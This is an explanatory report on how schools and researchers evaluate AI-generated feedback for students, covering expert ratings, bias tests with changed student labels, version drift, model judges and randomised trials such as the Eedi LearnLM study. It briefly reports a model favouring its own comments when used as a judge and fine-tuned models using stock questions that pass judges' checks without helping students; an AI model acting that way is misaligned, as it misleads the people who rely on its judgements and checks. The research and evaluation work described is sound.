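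The model, o1, averaged 8.5 points out of 10. The nine teaching assistants' averages ranged from 6.0 to 9.6, and two were higher than the model's. The model's main advantage was consistency, with 79% of its comments scoring at least 8, compared with 62% of the assistants'. The highest-scoring assistant was a co-instructor on the course and had a strong interest in teaching. All the assistants received written guidelines based on the five criteria and had as much time as they wanted, but no training. The study is therefore good evidence about courses in which assistants would otherwise write the comments, but weaker evidence about how o1 compares with an experienced teacher.

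The researchers consider hints of this sort ready for formative use on such questions. They found comments with 8 points or more generally acceptable, but regarded a zero on any criterion as disqualifying. A comment that misses the student's main error but earns full marks on everything else still gets 8 points, so a department that adopts the rubric should set a minimum for each criterion as well as for the total. The department should also record false statements separately, since the rubric has no criterion for accuracy alone. Human raters are still necessary, because o1 favoured its own comments when the researchers used it as a judge.

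### High ratings and learning

Expert ratings test the diagnosis and the advice in a comment, but not whether the student acts on it and learns.

In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026) compared teachers' ratings of feedback with students' behaviour. About 1,900 university students learning English had access to automatic comments on their language errors. Two of the three systems used GPT-4o to write the comments, and the third filled in templates. Four experienced teachers rated a sample of 581 comments and gave both GPT-4o systems an average of more than 4.3 out of 5. But about half of the students never opened the page with the comments. Comments that students marked with a "like" had an average teacher rating of 4.12, compared with 3.83 for those they disliked, but the difference was not statistically significant.

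Students rated only about 3% of the comments they saw. The study by Coyne and colleagues had no control group or pre- and post-tests, so it did not measure learning gains. High ratings may not mean that students learned, because almost all of GPT-4o's comments contained the correction, and a student could fix the sentence without understanding the rule.

Expert ratings are therefore more useful for rejecting a tool than for proving that it works. A tool that regularly misdiagnoses errors is unlikely to help, but one with good ratings still needs a trial that measures what students learn.

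### Ten criteria for trying out a tool

Most schools will not run a research study before they buy a product. The Center for Assessment, an American organisation that advises on educational testing, offers a simpler method based on a review of research. *Evaluating Generative AI Feedback in Classroom Assessment* (Yu, 2025) examined 33 research reviews, mostly about higher education, and found that they often called AI feedback "personalized" or "high-quality" without defining the terms. Yu also notes that older research on feedback tends to assume the comments are accurate because they usually came from teachers. When a language model writes the comments, someone has to check their accuracy first.

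In *Ten Criteria for Evaluating the Quality, Relevance and Usability of Generative AI*, Yu and Evans turned these findings into a list for schools. The first five criteria concern the comments and the other five concern the product. The last column gives examples of how a school could check each criterion.

| Criterion | What the school needs to know | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy | Are the comments correct and true to the student's work? | Two teachers mark every false statement |
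| 2. Alignment with standards | Do they address what students should be learning? | Compare them with the aims of the unit |
| 3. Clarity | Can these students understand them? | Ask a few students to explain a comment in their own words |
| 4. Specificity | Do they give the goal, the current position and a next step without doing the work? | Note which parts are missing |
| 5. Prioritisation | Do they focus on what matters most? | Name the main problem before reading the comment |
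| 6. Customisation | Can teachers edit comments and add their own rubric? | Load the school's rubric and run ten answers again |
| 7. Validity and reliability | Does the supplier have evidence of quality and learning? | Ask for the study, its date and the model version |
| 8. Types of input | Can the tool handle the formats students use? | Submit handwriting, a diagram and a recording |
| 9. Data and privacy | What does the supplier store, and can the school refuse? | Read the contract and try to delete a test account |
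| 10. Personalisation and accessibility | Can the tool adapt to reading level, language and disability? | Request two reading levels and try a screen reader |

Yu and Evans set no pass mark, so a school has to choose its own. For example, a mathematics department that wants to use a tool for statistics homework could collect last year's answers, remove the names and choose a sample that covers the different types of error. Two teachers would decide what each student needs before they see the tool's comment. The department could also mix in comments by their colleagues, typed in the same format, to learn how often people make mistakes on the same work.

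Before reading the comments, the teachers should agree on what counts as a serious error, for example a false statement about statistics or a diagnosis that would send a student to the wrong topic. They should also set the highest error rate they would accept. Otherwise, they may be tempted to excuse the faults of a tool they already like.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose the two teachers read 300 comments and find no serious errors. The true error rate *p* may still be above zero, since *n* independently sampled comments will all be clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this probability is only 5%:

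(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Comments read, no serious error found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

If teachers read 300 comments and find no serious errors, the upper bound on the error rate is still 1%, which would mean about 24 serious errors in an exercise the size of the Munich mock exam. To lower the bound to 0.1%, they would have to read 3,000 comments without finding a serious error, and the whole exercise produced fewer than that. A single serious error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. If the teachers recognise only 80% of serious errors, the bound is 1.25% even when they find none in 300 comments.

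The formula assumes that the comments are independent, but comments on the same task share a question, a stored solution and course notes, so they are often wrong together. In Munich, 13 of the 38 tasks had no faulty comments, while two tasks had more than 30 each and together accounted for over a third of the errors.

If the department had picked five of those 38 tasks at random and read 60 comments on each, it would have had a 75% chance of missing both of the worst tasks. In the extreme case, a fault affects either every comment on a task or none. The 300 comments then amount to five independent observations, and if none of the five tasks is faulty, the upper bound on the share of faulty tasks is 45%.

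Reading eight comments on each of the 38 tasks takes about the same effort and works much better. The quartile error affected almost half of the comments on its task, so a sample of eight would have included at least one faulty comment more than 99% of the time. This sample covers only those 38 tasks, though. When a lecturer adds a question, its stored solution may contain a new mistake, so someone should read the first few comments on every new task.

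## Controlled tests of the model: changed student details, repeated runs and automatic screening

Expert raters who compare a comment with the student's work can't tell whether the model would have written something different for a student with another name, or for the same student a minute later. Testing this requires running the model again, either with one detail changed or with the same input, and comparing the outputs.

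### One answer, two students

A counterfactual test starts with a large set of real student work. The tester sends each piece to the model twice, changing only one detail about the student in the instructions, such as a name, a pronoun or the sentence "The student has a learning disability." Language models rarely write the same comment twice, so the tester also repeats the first request exactly to see how much comments differ by chance.

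The tester then compares the comments, for example by counting words of praise, questions and remarks about grammar. Experts can also rate how much each comment demands of the student, without knowing which version they are reading. A difference is worth acting on if it is larger than the variation between comments from identical requests and is in the same direction across many pieces of work.

For the household answer, a model given no details about the student might write, "Count the households that earn more than 30,000, and look at your reason again." If the prompt mentions a learning disability, the model might write, "Great start! Remember that the mean adds up all the incomes." Both comments are true and friendly, but the second doesn't address the student's mistake.

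Some differences in feedback are fair. A student who is still learning English may need simpler wording, though the comment can still point out a weak argument. A student's ethnicity is no reason to change the advice on an essay. Testers should therefore decide in advance which features of a comment may change with each student detail and which should stay the same.

### Gender cues in essays and prompts

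In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) used 600 student essays to test how six models, all now old, responded to gender cues. In one experiment, they swapped gendered words inside the essays, using a list of 192 word pairs such as "he" and "she". They changed male words to female ones in half the essays and female words to male ones in the other half. In the other experiment, they left the essay unchanged, but the prompt introduced its writer as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school.

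The researchers turned each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The distance between two comments was 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their embeddings. They then shuffled the comments randomly between the two groups 5,000 times and checked whether the original groups were further apart than the shuffled ones. The table shows the effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

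| Model | Male words changed to female | Female words changed to male | John compared with Emily |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.27 | 0.02 | 1.19 |

Replacing male words with female ones in the essays shifted every model's comments, but the reverse swap had no measurable effect for any model. The shift was small, at 4 to 6% of the average distance between two sets of comments on unchanged essays. Some of it may come from comments quoting the changed words, because a comment that repeats "Seagoing Cowgirls" has a different embedding from one that repeats "Seagoing Cowboys", even if the advice is the same. But quotation alone would not explain why the reverse swap had no measurable effect.

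The second experiment is easier to interpret because the essay did not change. Changing the description of the writer had no effect on three models, a slight effect on GPT-5 mini and a strong effect on Llama-3-8B. But the name, pronoun and type of school changed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

A distance also doesn't show how the comments differ, so Du and colleagues examined samples from two models that had reacted clearly. Female cues led to a more personal style. With female words in the essay, Llama-3-8B used "you" and similar pronouns 15.8 times per 100 words, compared with 8.5 for the male originals. The researchers also report that boys received more suggestions and girls more instructions, but the evidence for this is thin. GPT-4o mini's score for language that supports a student's autonomy was 28.0 for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex, whose gender was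 unstated.

### Labels for ethnicity, language and disability

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) tested a wider range of student labels on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 70B, commented on each essay in the role of an English teacher. The prompt either gave no information about the student or added one sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American."

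For each label, the researchers found the 20 words that best distinguished comments on essays with that label from comments on the same essays with no label or a contrasting one, such as "White". They then measured how much of the comments' vocabulary came from that list, excluding very common words and words about the essay topic.

| Label in the prompt | Share of listed words without a label | Estimated share with the label |
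|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| English language learner | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Low achievement | 10.6% | 13.0% |

Comments for students labelled as English learners used words such as "spelling", "verb" and "apostrophe" more often, and "evidence", "reasoning" and "counterargument" less often. A student with this label would therefore get less feedback on their argument than a student without it who had written the same essay. Comments for students labelled as having a learning disability used simpler language and more encouragement, with words such as "great" and "let's". Students labelled as Black got more praise and more references to personal experience, but fewer remarks about claims and evidence. Some comments were odd, such as when GPT-3.5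 told a female student that community service could help "girls like us".

Tan and colleagues measured the words in the same comments they had chosen them from, so some increase was almost guaranteed. The table is therefore better for comparing labels than for proving that each one has an effect. The word lists are stronger evidence because every listed word differed significantly in frequency for more than one model.

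Names alone, such as Lakisha or Juan, had weaker and less consistent effects than explicit labels. The labels often had about ten times the effect of the students' actual background or the quality of the essay. A developer can therefore avoid much of the problem by keeping labels out of the prompt. If a student needs short sentences, the prompt can ask for them without mentioning a diagnosis. Leaving out labels won't remove cues in the essay itself, so the developer still has to test the system.

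No student read the comments in either study, so the effect of these differences on learning is unknown.

### Why a reviewer sees only half the comparison

A teacher reviewing a draft comment can't see what comment the same work would have received under another name unless someone generates it. Patterns across the class are hard to interpret because each student has written something different, and the comments should differ accordingly.

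Suppose comments for two groups of students differ by *d* standard deviations in some feature, such as the number of questions they ask. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, one needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

comments from each group. For a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, that means about 175 comments per group. The 117 teachers whom Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) studied in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* each reviewed 11.5 drafts on average. A teacher may also share the bias. Earlier research, which Tan and colleagues cite, found that teachers can overpraise minority students' work and hold back criticism for fear of appearing racist. The developer or the school therefore has to run the counterfactual test on the system before students use it.

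Testing programmes check fairness by comparing machine and human scores for each group of students, which requires a trusted human score for every answer. A counterfactual test needs only the model, because the student's work is identical in both copies. But this test can miss errors that come from the writing itself. If a model misreads sentences by second-language writers, it will misread both copies equally, and the test will find no difference. Experts must still check whether the diagnoses are equally accurate for work by different groups.

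### Repeated runs and new versions

A year group's average score can stay stable across repeated runs even when some students' results change. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model graded 435 exam scripts four times. The average hardly changed, and 412 students (94.7%) got the same pass or fail result each time, but the other 23 passed in some runs and failed in others.

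Repeated runs can also help to find the cause of faulty comments. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 10% of answers. If it gets the same answers wrong every time, the cause may be an ambiguous question or a mistake in the stored solution, which a teacher can correct. If it gets different answers wrong each time, editing the solution will probably do little. Comparing several drafts of the comment on the same answer will then expose many of the errors, because the drafts will disagree.

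Switching to a new model version can change marking more than rerunning the same version. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models as essay markers. The researchers predicted that updates would change how harshly the models marked but not how well they agreed with human raters. Severity changed in all five pairs, but agreement also clearly changed in four. Agreement, measured by QWK, improved slightly from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by about 0.09 to 0.13 from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. The models ran on a hosting platform where the system behind a model's name can change, so a school's marking model could change without the school choosing a new one.

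Rewriting the prompt may not restore the old behaviour. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had models review 24 research papers and told them that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 only 12%. Changes to the prompt or the surrounding software moved any one model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions never fell below 43. Peer review is very different from marking homework, and both studies measured verdicts rather than comments. Still, a model that judges the same work more harshly may also comment on different faults.

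A validation study therefore applies to only one combination of model version, prompt and course materials. The English product standards already call for developers to test new versions, and a department can make retesting easier by keeping the student work and the experts' diagnoses from the first study. The experts then only have to read the new comments, but they need to read many of them to tell whether the error rate has changed. If 9 of 300 comments had serious errors before an update and 18 of 300 have them afterwards, the error rate may have doubled, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time even if the true rate had not changed.

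### Screening drafts automatically

A simple program can run some checks without a language model. It can hold back a draft that is too long, contains the stored solution word for word, or quotes words the student never wrote. These rules take little computing power and work the same way after every model update, but they can't detect a wrong diagnosis that is well worded.

Model judges are meant to catch such faults. Qian and colleagues had human experts label 200 comments on artificial computer science assignments, then compared several judges with those labels. Judges that were only prompted, with or without examples, agreed with the experts on content quality at close to chance level (a kappa between −0.02 and 0.08). Training GPT-4.1 on 100 labelled comments raised kappa to 0.32. For hallucinations, the best judge, o3-pro with examples, reached 0.43, compared with an average of 0.70 for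 the human coders. The 0.43 may be inflated, because the coders could consult labels from o3 and o3-pro before deciding.

Simple accuracy makes the judges look much better. GPT-4.1 with plain instructions gave the same hallucination labels as the experts 81% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.12. If most comments contain no hallucinations, a judge that approves everything will be right most of the time. A school should therefore ask a supplier what share of faulty drafts the judge misses and what share of sound drafts it stops.

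*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) gives such figures for MagicSchool, an American company whose AI products serve millions of teachers. The company uses 21 judges, each checking for one type of fault. The judges check test cases and samples of past output so that staff can improve the products, but they don't block anything.

At first, nearly all the flags were false alarms. The team then had each judge repeat its check up to five times and raise a flag only if every run found the fault. It also chose the most suitable model for each judge and rewrote the instructions to reserve flags for clear, serious faults.

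| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on 2,482 artificial test cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were correct | 24 (0.6%) | 43 (48.9%) |
| False alarms as a share of all verdicts | 7.6% | 0.09% |
| Severe faults caught by the weakest judge | 73.3% | 100% |

The last row comes from a separate set of 570 cases in which the team deliberately created obvious, severe faults. The revised judges missed none of them. But the team tested some judges on as few as 12 of these cases, so a judge with a perfect result might still miss about a quarter of similar faults. The team also adjusted the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to count false alarms, so new cases could produce more false alarms. The tests don't measure how many moderate faults the judges miss.

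Many of the judges are also given only the model's output. A screen for formative feedback, like a human rater, also needs the student's work, the question and the stored solution.

Automated judges also need retesting after an update. When a supplier upgraded the model that MagicSchool used to judge factual accuracy, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not become less accurate.

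Rohlfs and colleagues warn that requiring every run to agree would not suit a system that screens output before users see it. Suppose a judge catches 80% of faulty drafts in a single run and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and its errors are independent between runs:

| When the system stops a draft | Faulty drafts stopped | Sound drafts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One run flags it | 80% | 5% |
| All five runs flag it | 33% | Almost none |
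| At least one of five runs flags it | More than 99.9% | 23% |

Real runs tend to make the same mistakes, so extra runs would change less than the table suggests. The right rule also depends on the consequences of a false alarm. At MagicSchool, a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, but a feedback tool can often respond to one by writing another draft.

A judge can also select which drafts a teacher reads. If 167 of 2,389 drafts were faulty, as in Munich, a single run at these invented rates would stop 134 faulty drafts and 111 sound ones. At a minute each, a teacher could read those 245 in about four hours, compared with almost 40 for the full set, but the other 33 faulty drafts would still reach students. As the feedback tool improves, a larger share of the drafts the judge stops will be sound. If only 12 drafts were faulty, it would stop about 10 of them along with 119 sound ones.

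Before relying on a model as a judge, a developer should compare its judgements with those of several people. Almousa and colleagues tested whether a model could replace human annotators, using a method that requires at least three annotators and 75 labelled examples. A large supplier could manage this, though testing the judge on rare faults would require many more examples.

### Legitimate comments that judges reject

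*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) used model judges to remove poor comments before comparing teachers with models. The 61 teachers, all experienced and American, had written 3,021 comments on school essays. The judges were three small, inexpensive models: GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Where they disagreed about accuracy or relevance, Claude Sonnet 5 decided.

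The researchers then read all 448 teacher comments that the process had rejected as inaccurate or unhelpful. Some, such as "same comment as earlier", deserved rejection, but others were legitimate. The judges had often penalised short corrections such as "comma after to" and praise with a personal purpose, such as a teacher's delight that a student had stayed in contact with the library. They had also rejected comments that correctly pointed out a contradiction with an earlier part of the essay, even though the judges had the whole essay to check.

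The judges rated 88.6% of the teachers' comments as accurate, compared with 100% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Part of this gap may reflect what the judges count as feedback, so the figures alone don't show that the models were better than the teachers. If the judges were used to screen comments, they would tend to remove the kinds that models already write least often.

### A narrower range of teaching

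After this filtering, Tan, Nam and colleagues compared the teachers' comments with those of six models. Claude Sonnet 5 sorted the comments by the work they called for and how they addressed the student. A comment could belong to several categories. People checked 100 comments and agreed with the model's labels more than 90% of the time.

| Type of comment | Teachers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a mechanical fix | 48% | 73% |
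| Asks the student to write more | 18% | 28% |
| Gives a correction | 25% | 56% |
| Gives a command | 47% | 73% |

Compared with teachers' feedback, the models' feedback less often included prompts for students to interpret their ideas, connect different parts of the essay or evaluate their own writing. It also included fewer questions and fewer descriptions of how a passage affected the reader, such as "I'm getting lost here on who is speaking!" The models used teachers' common types of comment even more often than teachers did, and the rare types even less often.

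The models' comments also resembled one another more closely than the teachers' did. Their average embedding similarity was 27 to 50% higher, and 48 to 59% higher when the researchers masked quotations and suggested wording. Much of the apparent variety in the models' comments therefore came from the essays they quoted.

When the prompt requested 20 different responses, the models used more varied words but mostly kept to the same types of comment. Two small models trained on teachers' comments asked questions more often than the teachers had, but relied on stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?", which could pass the judges' checks without helping the student.

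The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models because it measures each one against 61 teachers combined. A pupil usually has one English teacher at a time, whose feedback may be just as narrow. But pupils change teachers over the years, while a school that uses one model throughout may give them the same kind of comment every year.

A narrow range of comments can also be useful. For a short hint about a program, the consistency of o1's comments in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* may help more than variety would. But an essay gives a reader more to respond to, and a student who mostly gets corrections gets less practice judging the work independently. A trial would be needed to show whether such a student ends up writing worse essays.

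## Randomised trials with students

To find out whether comments help students learn, researchers have to compare students who get them with students who don't. In a randomised trial, researchers assign students to these groups at random, so the groups should differ only by luck in motivation, earlier knowledge and teaching. If one group later knows more, and the gap is too large to be luck, the feedback must have caused it. A trial tests every step from diagnosis to learning at once, so a disappointing result doesn't show which step failed.

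Comparing users with non-users gives much weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a study in which 6,000 pupils in Arizona had access to Goblins, a maths practice website with an AI tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less. But pupils who practise regularly may be more motivated, and might have done just as well without Goblins.

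### Success with help and learning

The student who gave the household answer can correct it a minute after getting the comment "One huge income raises the sum", but this shows only that they can use the comment. A later quiz, taken without a tutor, can show whether they have learned anything, for example with a question about why the average house price in a town is above the median.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, measured how nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school performed during maths practice and on a later exam. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a version whose prompt included solutions, common mistakes and an instruction to give hints instead of answers. A third group practised without AI. All three groups took the exam without AI.

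| Group | Practice problems, compared with no AI | Exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 127% better | About the same |

A supplier who measured only students' performance on the practice problems could have advertised both chatbots as great successes. The safeguards were all in the prompt and largely prevented the harm, so a product can become much safer without a teacher reading each message. But even the chatbot with safeguards didn't improve exam results.

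The harm probably occurred because students let the chatbot do the thinking. Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, a newsletter from a British maths platform, describes a related study of chess practice. Students who could request hints at any time did worse than students who got tips at regular intervals and couldn't ask for more. Comments on finished work carry less of this risk because the student has already made an attempt. The risk returns if the comment contains the corrected answer and the student only has to copy it.

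Other trials also found larger gains during practice than afterwards. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help with more than 6,000 middle-school students. Students with AI help were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. On a test a week later, the most encouraging gains were only marginally significant and were mostly on material from one of the practised exercises.

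What students learn with an AI tool can last after they stop using it. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed their own uses of AI, and the researchers measured learning mostly with supervised paper exams. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.59. The result covers many different designs, so it doesn't show that any particular feedback tool works.

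Evidence from randomised trials with students is recent. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched more than 800 papers for *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a review of research on schools, and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. Students did better while they had access to AI, but the effects were mixed when they worked without it. The review's November update (AI Hub for Education, 2026) counts 52 such studies. In England, the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces trials for 2027. One will test pupils without AI one to two weeks after a revision session, and another will test them after about three weeks.

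### A trial in which tutors checked every message

The best-known trial with human review took place in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) tested LearnLM, a now old version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash trained further for teaching. The 165 students were aged 13 to 15 and already used Eedi for an hour a week in maths lessons.

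Eedi's questions are multiple-choice, and each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception. When a student got the first question of a short unit wrong, the platform offered help and then asked the same question again. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a hint written in advance for that wrong answer, and 74 to chat with a tutor. They also randomly assigned each chat either to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM drafting messages for a tutor to check.

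The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, could approve, edit or replace each draft, and had to revise it until they would be satisfied to send it themselves. The screen looked the same in both kinds of chat, and LearnLM was instructed to use a tutor's name and not to mention AI. Students had learned during the consent process that tutors might use AI, but didn't know when. Their opinion of AI therefore can't easily explain a difference between the two kinds of chat.

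LearnLM had an easier task than most tools that comment on written work because the platform supplied the question, the student's answer, an explanation of the correct answer and the misconception behind the wrong one. Like GPT-3.5 in the German study of pupils' lab reports, LearnLM had to respond to an error that someone else had identified. The LearnLM team expect the results to provide little evidence about subjects such as history or literature, where answers depend more on interpretation.

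The researchers compared the three kinds of help on three outcomes. The estimates adjust for how well students had done before the trial, and the last column shows the percentage-point difference between reviewed LearnLM chats and human tutors.

| Correct answers | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with review | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | +1.8 (−1.7 to +5.4) |
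| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | +0.4 (−2.5 to +3.3) |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | +5.5 (−1.4 to +12.4) |

The first outcome mostly shows that students can use help they have just received. The third comes closest to measuring learning, because students answered the new question before getting any help with it. But the analysis included only students who reached the next topic on the same day, so it can't show whether they remembered anything a week later.

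### How sure the advantage is

Eedi overstated the result when it announced in a press release that AI tutoring with human review outperforms human tutors alone. The interval for the next topic runs from a small disadvantage to a large advantage. The researchers used Bayesian statistics, which combine the data with cautious starting assumptions to calculate how probable different effects are. They put the probability that reviewed LearnLM chats were better by any amount at 93.6%, which leaves about one chance in sixteen that human tutors were as good or better.

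The trial was too small to settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

sessions. For 66.2% and 60.7%, that is about 1,200 per group, and the trial had 328 and 376. In a later announcement, Eedi's *Launched*, the company itself calls the findings "signposts, not conclusions".

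Both kinds of chat clearly beat the written hints on the immediate outcomes, but the size of the gap is less certain. Students who cancelled a chat before the first message arrived got a hint instead, and the researchers counted them in the hint group. These students may have been in a hurry or less interested, which would make hints look worse than they are. This affects the comparison between LearnLM and human tutors much less, because students didn't know which kind of chat they were cancelling.

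### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unedited and changed or replaced the other 926. The research team also reports an approval rate of 76.4%, which includes drafts where a tutor changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji.

The number of characters changed is a poor measure of how much an edit matters. In one draft, LearnLM wrote that the student had given the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2. The tutor corrected the number to 3, but because this changed only one character, the draft counts among the 76.4% that needed almost no editing.

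Pacing was the main reason for 44.3% of the edits. LearnLM was prompted to use a Socratic style, which leads students to find their own mistakes through questions, and it often kept asking after a student had understood. In one case a student had the right answer, and the tutor replaced LearnLM's request for an explanation in the student's own words with the explanation itself. Interviewed tutors said that long questioning frustrated students until some lost interest.

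Another 33.6% of the edits made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% changed its tone. One tutor thought the emojis seemed fake, and another liked to greet students she had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier chats. A reviewer checking only for false statements would have left most of these drafts unchanged.

The approval rate per message also understates the tutors' role. A typical chat had about eight LearnLM messages. If edits were spread at random, only 0.744⁸, or about 9%, of such chats would have had no edits. Edits probably cluster in difficult chats and near the end of a chat, so the true share is likely to be higher. Still, many students must have received a mixture of LearnLM's teaching and the tutor's.

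Reviewing the drafts also reduced the time they saved. After the trial, six tutors took part in a simulation in which colleagues played the students. A tutor working alone handled 2.3 chats at once, and one who checked LearnLM's drafts handled 3.5. But each reviewed chat took 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, so the estimated number of chats per hour rose only from 35 to 41. The LearnLM team estimate that this lowers the cost per chat from about £1.00 to £0.86. The test was informal, but it suggests that checking every short message uses up much of the time drafting saves.

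### No group without review

No student in the trial received LearnLM's messages unchecked, so the trial can't support the conclusion that *Research Notes*, a summary from Stanford University, draws from it: that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". The high approval rate makes it plausible that an unsupervised version would have done reasonably well, but the trial provides no estimate of how well.

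The trial also can't show whether review helped. Tutors removed errors and stopped chats that were annoying students, which could have helped, but some of their edits may have had the opposite effect. In its newsletter, Eedi explains the results on the next topic by saying that experienced tutors tended to identify a misconception and fix it quickly, whereas LearnLM made students reason through it. If this is right, some of the tutors' edits for pacing may have removed useful practice. Without supervision, LearnLM might therefore have taught patient students more, while impatient ones gave up.

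Supervising LearnLM may have affected the human-only chats as well. The same tutors supervised LearnLM and taught in the human-only chats, often on the same day, and three of the five interviewed said they had learned new ways of teaching from LearnLM's drafts. If they used these in their own chats, the trial would underestimate LearnLM's advantage over tutors who had never seen it.

In another English experiment, teachers did best. Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan of the University of Cambridge gave students aged 16 to 18 difficult maths questions, with help from a human tutor, an AI tutor or internet search. Downes (2026), in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search*, notes that students had an easier time with the human tutor. The Chinese news site Eastmoney (2026) reports that the AI tutor, made by the American non-profit Khan Academy, may have helped students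 keep trying but was worse than teachers at helping them master hard problems. The experiment collected answers from 149 students in two 20-minute rounds, so it measured performance with help. It differs from the Eedi trial in too many ways for a comparison of their results to show the value of review.

### Five errors among how many drafts?

The research team reports no harmful content and five factual errors, or 0.1% of all 3,617 drafts. But the errors came from a review of the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or replaced. According to the appendix, tutors flagged errors while classifying the reasons for these edits, and the list of the five errors includes an edited version of each. Neither the main text nor the appendix describes anyone rereading the 2,691 approved drafts.

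The five errors are 0.5% of the drafts that people examined afterwards. Dividing by all the drafts gives the right error rate only if the tutors noticed every error during the live chats. If they noticed half, there were about ten errors, and five reached students. The rate would still be low, at 0.3%, but the missed errors matter most when deciding whether review works. Rereading the approved drafts would have taken fairly little work, as they were only a sentence or two long. If a careful second reader had found no errors in the 2,691, the upper bound on the error rate for similar drafts would have been about 0.1%.

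The Eedi trial also defined errors narrowly. About 310 drafts needed an edit for clarity or accuracy, but only five count as factual errors. One of the others asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant on a graph, and the tutor replaced it with a question about the number of students in the class. The draft was confusing but not factually wrong. In Munich, reviewers counted any comment that might mislead or confuse a student and arrived at 7%, so the Eedi trial's 0.1% can't be compared with that figure.

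Three of the five errors misrepresented what the student had done or what the question contained. For example, LearnLM wrote that one student had described a probability as "certain" when the student had chosen "impossible". A student would probably notice this mistake. Nobody knows whether students would notice any errors in the approved drafts, since errors that tutors overlook are likely to be less obvious.

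### The larger second trial

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial in spring 2026, with 1,525 students in ten schools. Each student stayed in one group throughout, so the trial can measure effects that build up over about 12 weeks. Each group received one of four kinds of support: ordinary practice materials, an AI tutor with information about the current question, the same tutor with information about the student's past work as well, or a human tutor alone. The main outcome is the score on STAR Maths, an independent standardised test.

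In *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, Brazão (2026) registered the trial plan before the intervention began, when Eedi expected 1,200 students to take part. The researchers designed the trial mainly to compare the two AI groups. They calculated that 375 students in each group would give them a 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations and a 99% chance of detecting one of 0.2.

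Eedi promised the results for summer 2026 and later, in its newsletter, for September, but they don't seem to have appeared by early December. They won't show whether the AI's messages need human review, because a human tutor again checked every one. Eedi plans to let the AI run independently and alert a moderator when a chat goes off track. The company could cite its approval rate in support of this plan, but neither trial tests it.

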